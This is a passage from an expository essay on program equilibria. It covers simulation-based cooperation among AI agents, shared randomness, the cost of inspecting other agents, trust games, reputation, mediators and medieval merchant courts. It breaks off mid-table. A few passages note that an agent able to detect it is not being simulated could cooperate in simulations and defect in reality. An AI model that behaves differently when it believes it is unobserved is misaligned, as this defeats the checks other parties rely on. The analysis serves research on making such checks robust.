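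When two of these programs meet, each run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating the other program, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. With ε at 0.05, the chain averages 19 simulations. Each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated, so the two real players both cooperate.

### Two players

Could A gain by submitting something else? Suppose B submits the grounded program and A submits one that stays at home with probability q. B's program stays at home only if it simulates A and the simulated A stays at home, which happens with probability (1 − ε)q. In the ditch example, A saves 0.25 by staying at home and loses 0.75 when B does, so A's expected gain is

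0.25q − 0.75(1 − ε)q.

This is positive only if ε is above two thirds. For other values of r, two grounded programs are in equilibrium if ε is at most 2(r − 1)/r. The condition matches the one for farmers who meet every season, who cooperate if the chance w of another season is above one third, with 1 − ε in place of w. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a game played only once.

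A program that simulates others treats two programs alike if they behave alike, even if their code differs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers mixed pairs, such as a grounded program and the proof-based FairBot. These two cooperate by the same Löb's theorem argument that applies to two FairBots. The grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so a proof that FairBot cooperates would also show that the grounded program cooperates, which is what FairBot needs to prove before cooperating.

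### Why simulating everyone fails

The obvious extension to a group of n programs is for each to contribute unconditionally with probability ε, and otherwise to run the other n − 1 and contribute only if they all do. Each run then starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) more on average. With 100 programs and ε = 0.05, the expected number of runs grows about 94-fold at each level of simulation.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove that such a process may never end if each run starts more than one other on average. With three players and ε at 0.05, it has only about a 5% chance of ending. For n players, it is certain to end only if ε is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three players and 0.99 for 101.

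Programs that contribute blindly 99% of the time will hardly deter a free-rider. A player who never contributes saves 1 − r/n. Each of the other n − 1 players stops contributing with probability 1 − ε, and each one who stops lowers the free-rider's payoff by r/n. Free-riding therefore brings no net gain if ε is at most n(r − 1)/(r(n − 1)). The table compares the two limits for r = 1.5, again by arithmetic.

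| Group size n | Smallest ε that makes the simulations sure to end | Largest ε at which free-riding doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | any above 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

With four or more players, no ε satisfies both limits. A group of three can only just satisfy both, but its programs have an infinite average running time. For other values of r, the method fails in any group with more than 2r members.

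### Simulating one member at random

A program can avoid the explosion by running the program of just one other member, picked at random, and copying its action. Cooper and colleagues show that this works when ε is at most 1/3 in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, which is the public goods game with r = 1.5 and rescaled payoffs.

Their calculation extends to n players. Suppose one player withholds its contribution with probability q, and let p be the probability that any given other player withholds as a result. Such a player withholds if it simulates somebody and sees that program withhold. It picks the deviator with probability 1/(n − 1), and otherwise somebody in the same position as itself, so

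p = (1 − ε)(q + (n − 2)p)/(n − 1), which gives p = (1 − ε)q/(1 + ε(n − 2)).

The deviator saves (1 − r/n)q and loses (n − 1)(r/n)p. It has nothing to gain if

ε ≤ n(r − 1)/(n² − 2n + r).

When r is 1.5, the limit is 1/3 for three players, as Cooper and colleagues found, and about 0.005 for a hundred. At 0.005, a program runs a chain of about 195 simulations before one of them contributes outright. So a hundred farmers could keep their ditch clear if each ran about 200 simulations, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

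Simulating many agents at once takes surprisingly little computation in the public goods game, because targeted punishment makes no difference there and so no agent needs to know who defected first.

### Finding out who defected first

Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the group does need to know. In farming terms, two farmers and a warden share a ditch. Each farmer can cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and keep 8. The warden can do nothing, or take 3 from one farmer and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

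A farmer gains 5 by defecting. The other farmer can reduce that by 3 by defecting in return, and the warden can take away another 3. Either penalty alone would still leave the defector with a gain of 2, but both together leave him with a loss of 1.

Suppose farmer B defects, and farmer C's program simulates B and defects in return. A warden who simulates only C sees a defection and fines C, which gives B another 3. The warden could avoid this mistake by simulating both farmers to find out what each was reacting to, but then the simulations branch and may never end. Cooper and colleagues check the possible ways of dividing a single simulation between the two farmers and find that none works. The warden needs a history of what everyone did at each step.

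### Building a shared history

Cooper and colleagues construct this history by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following.

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it acts at once, for instance by contributing.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program in the group, including itself, on the sequence with the first T numbers removed. Each of these programs finds a number below ε at the front and acts at once. Their actions are the first step of the history.
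4. It runs them all again with T − 1 numbers removed, then T − 2, and so on until only the first number is missing. Each time, the simulated programs have one more step of history to react to.
5. It applies its own rule to the T steps it has collected. A farmer's rule might be to cooperate if everyone always has, and the warden's might be to fine whoever defected first.

If ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, then T is 3. The program first runs everyone on the sequence starting at 0.02, then on the one starting at 0.88, and finally on the one starting at 0.31.

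Because each simulated program gets a shorter sequence than the program that runs it, the simulations always reach 0.02 and stop, even if the players have chosen different values of ε. A program can't detect whether anyone has removed numbers from the front of its sequence, so it can't cooperate in simulations and defect in reality.

Programs may also have private random numbers, which could make a program's simulated action differ from its real one. If a simulated program uses them, the history shows a blank instead of its action, and the other programs can punish a blank as they would a defection.

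### How many runs it takes

Following these steps literally wastes a lot of computation, because every simulated program builds its own history by simulating everyone again. If all programs use the same ε, one program with n players and a history of T steps starts (n + 1)ᵀ − 1 runs, which is over a million for a hundred players and three steps. When ε is small, the number of runs grows faster with the length of the history than the probability of that length shrinks, so the expected running time is infinite even though the programs are sure to finish.

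Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. At each step, every copy of a member's program reads the same numbers and does the same thing, so only n simulations are distinct. A program that stores its results needs at most nT runs. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the history has 19 steps on average, so each program makes about 1,900 runs. If the members don't pool their results, the whole group makes about 190,000.

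The number of runs grows only in proportion to n if ε can stay the same as the group grows, as it can in the public goods game. Suppose everyone else contributes as long as all members contributed at every earlier step. A free-rider then benefits only when T is 0, because only then do the others contribute unconditionally. It gets r(n − 1)/n with probability ε and nothing otherwise, compared with r − 1 for contributing. The limit on ε is the same as in the last column of the table and never falls below 1/3. At 1/3 the average history has two steps, so a group of a hundred needs 200 runs per program, about as many as when each program simulates one member at random.

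How much computation 200 runs take depends on the agents. Programs of a few lines run in almost no time, but each run of a large neural network has to compute its decision in full. These games deduct nothing from a player's payoff for running simulations, unlike the two-player games in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023).

### What shared randomness makes possible

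Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players, given shared randomness and a small enough ε. It covers nearly the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's theorem, but doesn't require the programs to have identical text. The programs keep cooperating even if somebody rewrites one of them without changing what it does.

In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) had already used a shared device to make the programs in a group stop simulating at the same depth, and proved a similar theorem. But they assumed that programs can read each other's exact probabilities of taking each action, whereas Cooper and colleagues' programs get only one action from each run.

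To generate the shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string of zeros and ones in its program. The programs combine the strings by writing a 1 wherever an odd number of players have a 1, and generate the sequence from the result. If the other players choose their strings at random, a player can't influence the outcome through its choice of string. A string of limited length can produce only a limited number of sequences, so one of them has the largest T. A program that recognised that sequence would know that it wasn't in a simulation and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be very hard to exploit if the strings are long, but they leave the details to future work.

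### When the players draw their own numbers

Without a shared sequence, each program draws its own numbers and gets its own T. The programs still finish without extra runs, but one member may notice a defection that another misses. This is a problem if a punishment works only when several members carry it out together.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects grabs 14 and leaves nothing for those who cooperate. If all three grab, the third in line gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do so, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a grab. Pirate 1 is first in line, so he gets 14 from a grab even if the others grab too. The other two can therefore punish him only by both hiring lawyers.

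With shared randomness, the other two either both notice a grab or both miss it. A pirate who always grabs gets 14 with probability ε and 9 otherwise, which averages less than 10 if ε is below 1/5. The pirates can therefore sustain full cooperation.

Without it, pirate 1 can submit a program that grabs with probability 3/4 and decides by looking at a number further along its sequence, which the others' simulations never remove. All of pirate 2's simulations of him then agree. They show him grabbing every time, with probability 3/4, or never. The same is true of pirate 3's simulations, independently of pirate 2's and of what pirate 1 really does. Both therefore hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 then gets 9. In the other 7/16 he gets 14 if he grabs and 10 if he doesn't, or 13 on average. His expected payoff is at least

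9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If the others respond by grabbing instead, he gets at least 10.66. Either way he does better than the 10 he would get by cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

A cleverer simulation scheme would not solve this. Cooper and colleagues prove that the pirates cannot sustain full cooperation with any programs that use the others' code only to run it, provided the programs don't refuse to halt as a punishment. Each such program simulates to a depth that varies from run to run. A pirate can choose to defect only when his simulations go deep, and another pirate detects this only if his own simulations go deeper. Suppose pirate 1 defects only beyond a depth that he reaches at least 3/4 of the time. To deter him, pirate 2 must go at least one level deeper at least 3/4 of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect at that depth, so pirate 1 must go deeper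 again, equally often. The required depth keeps increasing without limit, and no program can reach every depth 3/4 of the time.

More simulations do help in some games. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns the $4, then player 2 earns $2.25 on average by keeping everything a quarter of the time, compared with $2 by always returning the $4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if the $4 is returned in both, player 2 earns the most by always returning it.

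In many social dilemmas, the players don't need shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games with additively separable payoffs, in which each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action. In these games, it matters how often each member punishes but not whether members punish at the same time. The warden's game is one such game, and its players can sustain full cooperation if ε is below 1/6. The public goods game is another, because each contribution adds r/n to everyone's payoff whatever the others do. If the ditch carried water only when at least eight of ten farmers dug, payoffs would not be separable and the theorem would not apply.

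### Watching one simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes games in which all the agents watch the same simulation. A device runs copies of all the agents facing the same decision, and the real agents see what the copies do before making their own choice.

A single simulation wouldn't help, because agents who had just watched it would know that they were real and that nobody would react to their choice, so they would defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the copies a device too, and the copies' copies, and so on. Each time, the device has a small chance of failing, say 1%, in which case the agents using it have to act immediately. The innermost copies act first, then the agents one level up see what they did and act, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

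However many simulations an agent has watched, it has only a 1% chance of being real. Suppose the others contribute as long as everyone has contributed in every simulation so far. If the agent is real, it gains 1 − r/n by free-riding. If it is a copy, the agents watching it stop contributing, and so does everyone above them, so the real agent loses r − 1. In a group of a hundred with r = 1.5, a free-rider has a 1% chance of gaining 0.985 and a 99% chance of losing 0.5. This assumes, as Kovarik and colleagues do, that copies care only about outcomes in the real world.

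They prove that, for any number of players, the set-up is equivalent to a repeated game whose chance of ending after each round equals the chance of a refusal. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. The ordinary folk theorem therefore applies, including its unfair outcomes. Cooper and colleagues regard their own programs, which use shared randomness, as roughly a way to get the same result without a central device. But the device needs fewer runs. With a hundred members and a 5% chance of refusal, it makes about 1,900 for the whole group, while each of Cooper and colleagues' programs makes about 1,900.

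The players need someone they trust to run the device. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob would each donate to a charity if the other did. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts from the nested simulations and outputs a donation, and she pays out the amounts that the top-level programs output. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace Cecile by letting the players run the simulation jointly, so that nobody learns anything if one of them departs from the procedure.

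The copies must also be unable to tell that they are copies. This is easy in Cecile's case, because the programs receive only a list of numbers. If the agents had to make the donations themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply as the agents have more contact with the outside world, which would rule out simulation for many of the tasks people want AI agents to do.

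A known limit on the number of simulations can also make agents defect. Suppose everybody knows that the device never nests more than three simulations. Agents who have watched three know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have watched two can then expect those above them to defect regardless of what they themselves do, so they defect as well, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost copies. Any real computer has some limit, but it may not matter much in practice. With a 5% chance of refusal each time, the chance of reaching a limit of a thousand is less than one in a billion billion.

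Finally, every player has to agree to take part, by handing its decision to an agent that the device can copy. Kovarik and colleagues find this reassuring, because players who can refuse will presumably agree only if they expect to do better than without the device. But in a group of a hundred, all hundred must agree, and a member who expects the other 99 to go ahead anyway may prefer to stay out.

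## What each inspection costs, and how a group can share the cost

Running another agent's program takes computing time, and working out what its code does may take a programmer days. The programs in the last section could run one another without losing any payoff. In Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper on two-player games, however, one player can give up an amount c of its payoff, called the simulation cost, to learn exactly what the other will do and then make the best reply. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated.

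### Lending money to a robot

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a trust game in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. Alice can lend the money or walk away. If she lends it and the robot cooperates, she and Bob split a profit of $40,000. If the robot defects, Bob keeps her money. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

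| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lends | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects, so she doesn't lend and both get nothing. Suppose she can pay c to simulate it. If she always simulated, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, and she could save c by lending without simulating. If she never simulated, Bob would send a robot that defects. Alice therefore lends in equilibrium only if both of them are unpredictable.

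Let q be the probability that Bob sends a robot that defects, and s the probability that Alice simulates it. Her average payoffs are

lending without looking: 20(1 − q) − 100q

simulating first: 20(1 − q) − c

She is willing to do either only if the two are equal, so q is c/100. Bob gets 20 from a cooperative robot whatever Alice does, and 100 from a robot that defects, but only if she doesn't look. He is willing to send either only if 100(1 − s) = 20, so s is 0.8. On average Alice earns 20 − 1.2c and Bob earns 20.

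| Simulation cost c | Robots that defect | Loans that Alice checks first | Thefts | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 2% | 8 |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 80% | 0.02% | 19.88 |

As simulation gets cheaper, Bob betrays Alice less often, but she doesn't check more often. She has to check just often enough to make defection no better for Bob than cooperation, and that depends on his payoffs, which don't include c. Her own payoffs do include c, so it affects how often Bob betrays her. If he betrayed her less often than c/100, she would stop checking, and he would then do better to betray her more. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that in two-player games the simulating player's behaviour stays the same as c changes, except at a finite number of values of c where the kind of equilibrium changes. In the example, this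 happens at about 16.7. Above that, Alice would lose money on average, so she walks away. To make her check less, somebody would have to reduce what Bob can gain by betrayal.

Most of Alice's losses come from checks that find nothing wrong. Of the 1.2c total, she spends 0.8c on simulations, loses 0.24c to thefts, and forgoes 0.16c in profits when she detects a bad robot and walks away.

A low simulation cost doesn't remove the old equilibrium either, as long as it is above zero. If Bob always sends a robot that defects, Alice already knows what she would find, so she doesn't simulate the robot, and Bob then has no reason to send anything else.

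Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to what they call generalised trust games, where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the second player could publicly commit to an action before the first one moved. They prove that, subject to a technical condition about ties, every such game has an equilibrium that involves some simulation and is better for both players, provided the cost of simulation is low enough.

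The farmers' ditch is not a game of this kind, because A does better by staying at home even if B commits to digging, so B gains nothing by committing. Alice, by contrast, wants to lend to a robot that she knows will cooperate. The theorem therefore supports the view that easy simulation creates trust, but it doesn't show that simulation solves social dilemmas in which everyone is tempted to defect.

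### Robots that toss coins

In the cases so far, simulating the robot shows Alice exactly what it will do. If the robot uses random numbers that she can't predict, she learns only the probability of each action, which makes simulation useless in the simple trust game.

Kovařík and colleagues explain why in their 2024 paper. Suppose Bob sends a robot that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice will still lend to it, since a 1% risk leaves her with a good average profit. Bob can therefore lower the rate further. At 85% she would still earn 2 on average, enough to pay for a simulation at that price. But she has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to lend, so Bob can go down to about 83.3%, where lending earns her nothing on average. She then couldn't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulating she doesn't lend.

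They prove that this weaker kind of simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both players if the second player sees the first player's move before choosing and never picks a response that is worse for both. But it can help if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose that under partial trust each of them earns 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell how far she trusts it. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore has a reason to lower the rate no further than 88%, where she still earns about 5.9 on average.

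In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% robot and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. If simulation costs 2, Bob sends the always-defecting robot 8% of the time. Alice then earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17, whereas with perfect prediction they would earn 17.6 and 20.

Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation also helps in some games where the players must coordinate as well as trust each other. But they prove that working out whether it helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so a simple test for all games is unlikely. Bob loses money because of his robot's hidden randomness, so he would do better with a robot that has none, if Alice could be sure it had none.

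### From one partner to ninety-nine

These results are all for two players. The first section gave a limit for groups. If each member of a public goods game pays c to inspect each of the others, the inspections use up the whole gain from cooperation once the group has 1 + (r − 1)/c members, which is 11 when r is 1.5 and c is 0.05.

This limit depends on r staying the same as the group grows. If each contribution instead adds a fixed amount to every member's payoff, as with the lighthouse, the gain from cooperation grows with the group. If c is less than that fixed amount, the gain in a large enough group covers all its inspections.

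It also depends on whether the work of inspecting one member stays the same as the group grows. The better simulation schemes in the last section meet this condition, because a program that stores its results learns about everyone from a number of runs proportional to n. But if every member's code has to be checked against everyone else's, the work per inspection may rise in proportion to n. The maximum group size then grows only with the square root of the factor by which inspection becomes more efficient, so an inspection would have to take a hundredth of the work at any given group size to allow a group ten times as large.

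The formula includes a new inspection every time the group plays, which is too pessimistic if programs rarely change. If an inspection remains valid for ten seasons, each member can inspect about ten times as many others with the same resources.

Its most doubtful assumption is that everyone inspects everyone else. Members might not be willing to, for the same reason that Alice doesn't always check. If the others are all going to contribute, an inspection only confirms it. Members also don't need to inspect everyone, because they can check less often or share the results.

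### Checking less as trust grows

People who deal with each other for years usually stop checking everything. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as this reduced checking in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. Their players meet in pairs for an average of 50 rounds, and a player has to pay to find out whether its partner cooperated in a given round. Alice checks what a partner is about to do, whereas these players check what a partner has already done.

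Five strategies compete. The right-hand column shows how many times each one checks a partner that seems trustworthy in 50 rounds, with the settings that Perret and colleagues mostly use.

| Strategy | What it does | Checks paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | 0 |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | 0 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | 50 |
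| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit for tat until it has counted three more cooperations than defections. It then cooperates and checks a quarter of the rounds. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit for tat for good | about 15 |
| Trust exploiter | Cooperates until the partner has had time to trust it, then always defects | 3 |

If each player gains 1 from a round of mutual cooperation and loses 0.25 for each check, two players using tit for tat earn 37.5 each in 50 rounds. Two trusting cooperators earn about 46 each. An exploiter can defect about four times before a trusting cooperator checks. Even at the highest temptation in the model, it earns only about 10 from the whole relationship, because it gives up more than 40 rounds of cooperation.

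Perret and colleagues calculate how often each strategy would appear in a population of 100 players who tend to copy those with higher payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting cooperators are the most common type when each check lowers the checking player's payoff by a moderate amount, but unconditional defectors are the most common when it lowers the payoff by a large amount. Adding the two trust strategies to the other three increases cooperation for every reduction they tested.

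Trust makes little difference in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Reciprocity helps cooperation start there, but players who always cooperate then take over because they lose no payoff to checking.

Trusting cooperators also cope better with mistakes. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates and cooperation breaks down. A trusting cooperator usually isn't checking, so it keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust raises cooperation most when players make mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds. In the stag hunt, trust helps only if players make mistakes.

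But a player can be too trusting. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation falls when trusting cooperators check 4% of rounds instead of 25%. An exploiter then gets away with about 21 defections in a 50-round game, which brings its earnings much closer to those of honest players. Checking less increases cooperation in the games where defecting is less tempting. This matches the lending example, where Alice must check more often when Bob has more to gain by betraying her.

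Perret and colleagues fix the checking rate in advance instead of letting it evolve, and their players never regain lost trust. They leave groups larger than two to future work. If group members could save as much on each partner as the trusting cooperators do, the break-even group size at a price of 0.05 would rise from 11 to about 35. But each member would still have to get to know all the others separately.

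### Sharing the results

If each of a hundred agents inspects all the others, they carry out 9,900 inspections. If somebody inspects each agent once and publishes the result, the group needs only 100. If all hundred run the same code, the group needs one inspection of the code and one quick check per agent to confirm that the agent runs it.

When r is 1.5, a group of 100 gains 50 in total from full cooperation. The next table shows how much the group could pay for each inspection before losing all of this gain, assuming publishing and identity checks cost nothing.

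| Arrangement | Inspections for 100 members | Highest affordable price, 100 members | Highest affordable price, 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone inspects everyone else | 9,900 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| One published inspection per member | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One inspection of common code | 1 | 50 | 500 |

Publishing the results saves as much as dividing the cost of each inspection by 99. It also removes the limit on group size, because each new member adds one inspection and a gain of 0.5 that covers its cost. When members share the same code, larger groups have an advantage because they split a single inspection cost among more members.

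The identity checks can be as simple as CliqueBot's comparison of two texts, but matching copies of a program may still behave differently if they have different memories or instructions. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that an agent's owner could hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it. Any mistake in the one inspection would also apply to all hundred members.

A group can save further by inspecting members at random. Suppose it does so before anyone contributes, and nobody contributes if it finds a free-rider. The free-rider gets r(n − 1)/n if the group misses it and 0 otherwise, so free-riding doesn't pay if the chance of inspection is at least

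1 − n(r − 1)/(r(n − 1)).

With r at 1.5, the necessary rate is about 66% for a hundred members and never more than two thirds, so 67 random inspections would be enough. As in the lending example, the rate depends on the temptation to defect, not on the cost of an inspection.

Under all these arrangements, members who contributed nothing can use the results once they are public, so each member would prefer that somebody else did the inspecting. The group has replaced one public goods game with another that requires a much smaller total contribution.

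### Reputation

Reputation lets agents share what they know about each other. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) explains how Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled it in 1998 with an "image score". Agents meet in pairs, and one can give up some of its own payoff to help the other. Everyone can see an agent's score, which rises by one when the agent helps and falls by one when it refuses. "Discriminators" help only those with a good score. Under some restrictive assumptions, natural selection eliminates the defectors if there are enough discriminators to begin with.

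Agents in this model can cooperate with strangers, which becomes more important as groups grow. Phelps points out that private experience of a partner is less useful in a larger group because the two are less likely to meet again. If pairs form at random, the chance that an agent's next partner is the same as its last is 1 in 9 in a group of ten and 1 in 999 in a group of a thousand. In Phelps's own model, agents in groups of intermediate size end up relying on both private experience and reputation.

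However, the image score doesn't record why an agent refused to help. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses a point, just as a defector does for refusing to help anyone, so agents who see only the score can't tell the two apart. The same problem arose with reciprocators in the public goods game.

Phelps also describes a 1996 model by the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn, in which an agent can pay a fixed fee to learn whether its partner is inclined to cooperate. With this fixed fee, population size doesn't affect how much members finally contribute. Phelps considers the fee unrealistic because the model doesn't specify where the information comes from or whether it becomes less reliable in larger groups. But if some institution could supply reliable information for a fixed fee, group size would matter much less.

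### Mediators and merchant courts

A mediator is a trusted program or person that agents can authorise to act for them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators as a way to keep cooperation stable even when several agents deviate together. The mediator can't force anyone to use it, but everybody knows in advance what it will do with any authority it receives.

For the ditch, the mediator could promise to dig on behalf of all the farmers if every one of them signs up, and on behalf of nobody otherwise. The incentives are the same as with CliqueBot, but the farmers no longer need identical programs, and each has to understand only the mediator instead of predicting what the other 99 farmers will do. That takes a hundred inspections if they all check for themselves, or one if they share the result.

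Merchants in medieval Europe faced a harder problem, because nobody could act on their behalf in every deal. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the courts that settled their disputes. In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past. Two honest traders earn 1 each from a deal, but a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more, so without further information everyone cheats.

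The court, or "law merchant", works as follows.

1. Before a deal, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. If one trader then cheats, the victim can pay to appeal, but only if the victim asked the court about the partner beforehand.
3. The court orders the cheat to pay damages, but has no power to make him pay.
4. If he doesn't pay, the court records this. Future partners who ask about him will refuse to deal with him honestly.

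Under the second rule, traders who want the court's protection must pay for the information that keeps everyone honest. This stops members from leaving the inspecting to others. Partners also cheat traders who don't ask for this information.

The damages have to be high enough to make cheating unprofitable and an appeal worthwhile, but low enough that a cheat would rather pay them than lose all his future trade. That trade is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) to him, where Q is the fee and δ is the value of the next deal relative to the present one. Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which cheating brings 7, the fee is one third, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Honest trade can still survive if δ is at least 0.9. Damages of 6 then leave a cheat with 1, which is what he would have earned honestly.

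If the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for appeals or damages. Each trader earns 1 − Q from a deal, even with infinitely many traders in the model. Q is the fixed fee in Heckathorn's model, but here we also learn what the fee buys. Asking around would cost much more, because a trader would have to find the partner's previous partners and check their stories.

But these traders deal with one partner at a time. A farmer who shares a ditch with 99 others depends on all of them at once and would have to pay 99 fees, unless the court could certify the whole group in one answer.

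### Do institutions make better modelling unnecessary?

Medieval merchants were no better at predicting each other than earlier generations had been. Milgrom and colleagues argue that their trade grew because someone kept a list. The Kayapó villages in the first section may have grown in a similar way, by dividing into segments. One could conclude that groups grow by inventing institutions, and that easier modelling has little to do with it.

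The example of states also supports this objection. Milgrom and colleagues note that when a state can seize a cheat's property, traders don't need to ask about their partners, so every trader saves the fee on every deal. They suggest that the state mainly made enforcement cheaper, since merchants could already enforce contracts without it.

The historical evidence for the private courts that Milgrom and colleagues describe is disputed. They took much of their inspiration from the fairs of Champagne, which dominated European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with public authorities' policies. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the local lord could appoint the judges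 and that the fairs could imprison cheats. The criticism doesn't affect their mathematics, but it removes their best example of a large market that managed without public enforcement. It also strengthens the case for institutions over individual knowledge.

A defender of cheap modelling can reply that institutions also have to find out what people did or will do, so they become cheaper to run when this is easier. Suppose cheating brings 2 and the fee is 0.5. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, honest trade then requires δ to be at least 0.67. If the fee falls to 0.01, a δ of just over 0.5 is enough, so the court can serve people who trade less often. Honest traders also keep 0.99 from each deal instead of 0.5. Appeals might become cheaper too, since a judge could rerun a program to see whether it cheated.

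Both sides are right about part of the total effort, which is the number of inspections multiplied by the effort each one takes. Publishing the results divides the number of inspections by four in a group of five, so a modest reduction in the effort per inspection can matter as much. In a group of a thousand, publishing divides the number by 999. The larger the group, the more it gains from organising its inspections compared with any given reduction in the effort each one takes. Easier modelling is therefore unlikely to produce very large cooperating groups if every member has to model every other, but it could make the institutions that hold them together much easier to run.

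### Who checks the inspector?

An inspector who works for the whole group may be lazy, because if nearly all members are honest, approving everybody without looking will nearly always be right. Paying more doesn't solve this. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) observe that even if Bob paid Alice to simulate his robot, she would be tempted to do it carelessly and keep some of the money. A group could have two inspectors examine each member independently and compare their reports, though this fails if the inspectors copy each other. A hundred members would need 200 inspections, only about 2% of the 9,900 needed if every member inspected every other.

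An inspector may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to falsely report that an honest trader has an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. In the equilibrium they describe, traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand repeatedly, so they refuse and don't use the court for that deal. The judge loses his fee and gains nothing from the threat.

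This protection requires traders to value the future slightly more than they would under an honest judge. Otherwise a trader might pay the bribe, cheat his next partner and abandon honest trade for good. In the example where cheating brings 7, δ has to be at least 0.91 instead of 0.9. Milgrom and colleagues expect the opposite kind of bribe to be harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid judgment can offer the judge a share of his future gains from cheating in return for hiding the judgment. Both would profit, and the paper doesn't solve this case.

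If the group appoints a second inspector to watch the first, someone has to watch the second one too. The members can avoid this by checking the inspector themselves, which takes another hundred inspections if they all do it. Like Alice, they may not need to check every time, but they have to check more often if the inspector could gain more by lying. They can only do this if they understand the inspector, so it helps if the inspector is a simple program whose code anyone can read.

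Proofs work better where they are available. Finding a proof that a program will cooperate may take an enormous search, but checking it takes little work. One inspector can therefore do the search and publish the proof, and members can check it without trusting the inspector. By contrast, a member who doubts a published simulation has to run it again, which takes as much computation as the first run.

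## Incomplete and mistaken models of other agents

Most of the agents discussed so far know either exactly what the others will do or nothing about it. Real agents usually have partial knowledge. A firm that deals with another firm's AI agent may be able to send it questions without seeing its weights, or may know only which base model it runs on. The firm's model of that agent then leaves several possibilities open, and may also be wrong.

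### How much two programs need to know

Duclaux and colleagues call this in-between situation partial transparency. They studied it in a prisoner's dilemma where they could vary how much the programs knew about each other. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. These payoffs are four times the two farmers' payoffs, so the results apply directly to their ditch.

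The players choose from eight programs.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the other program cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the other program defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the other program defects against DefectBot but cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
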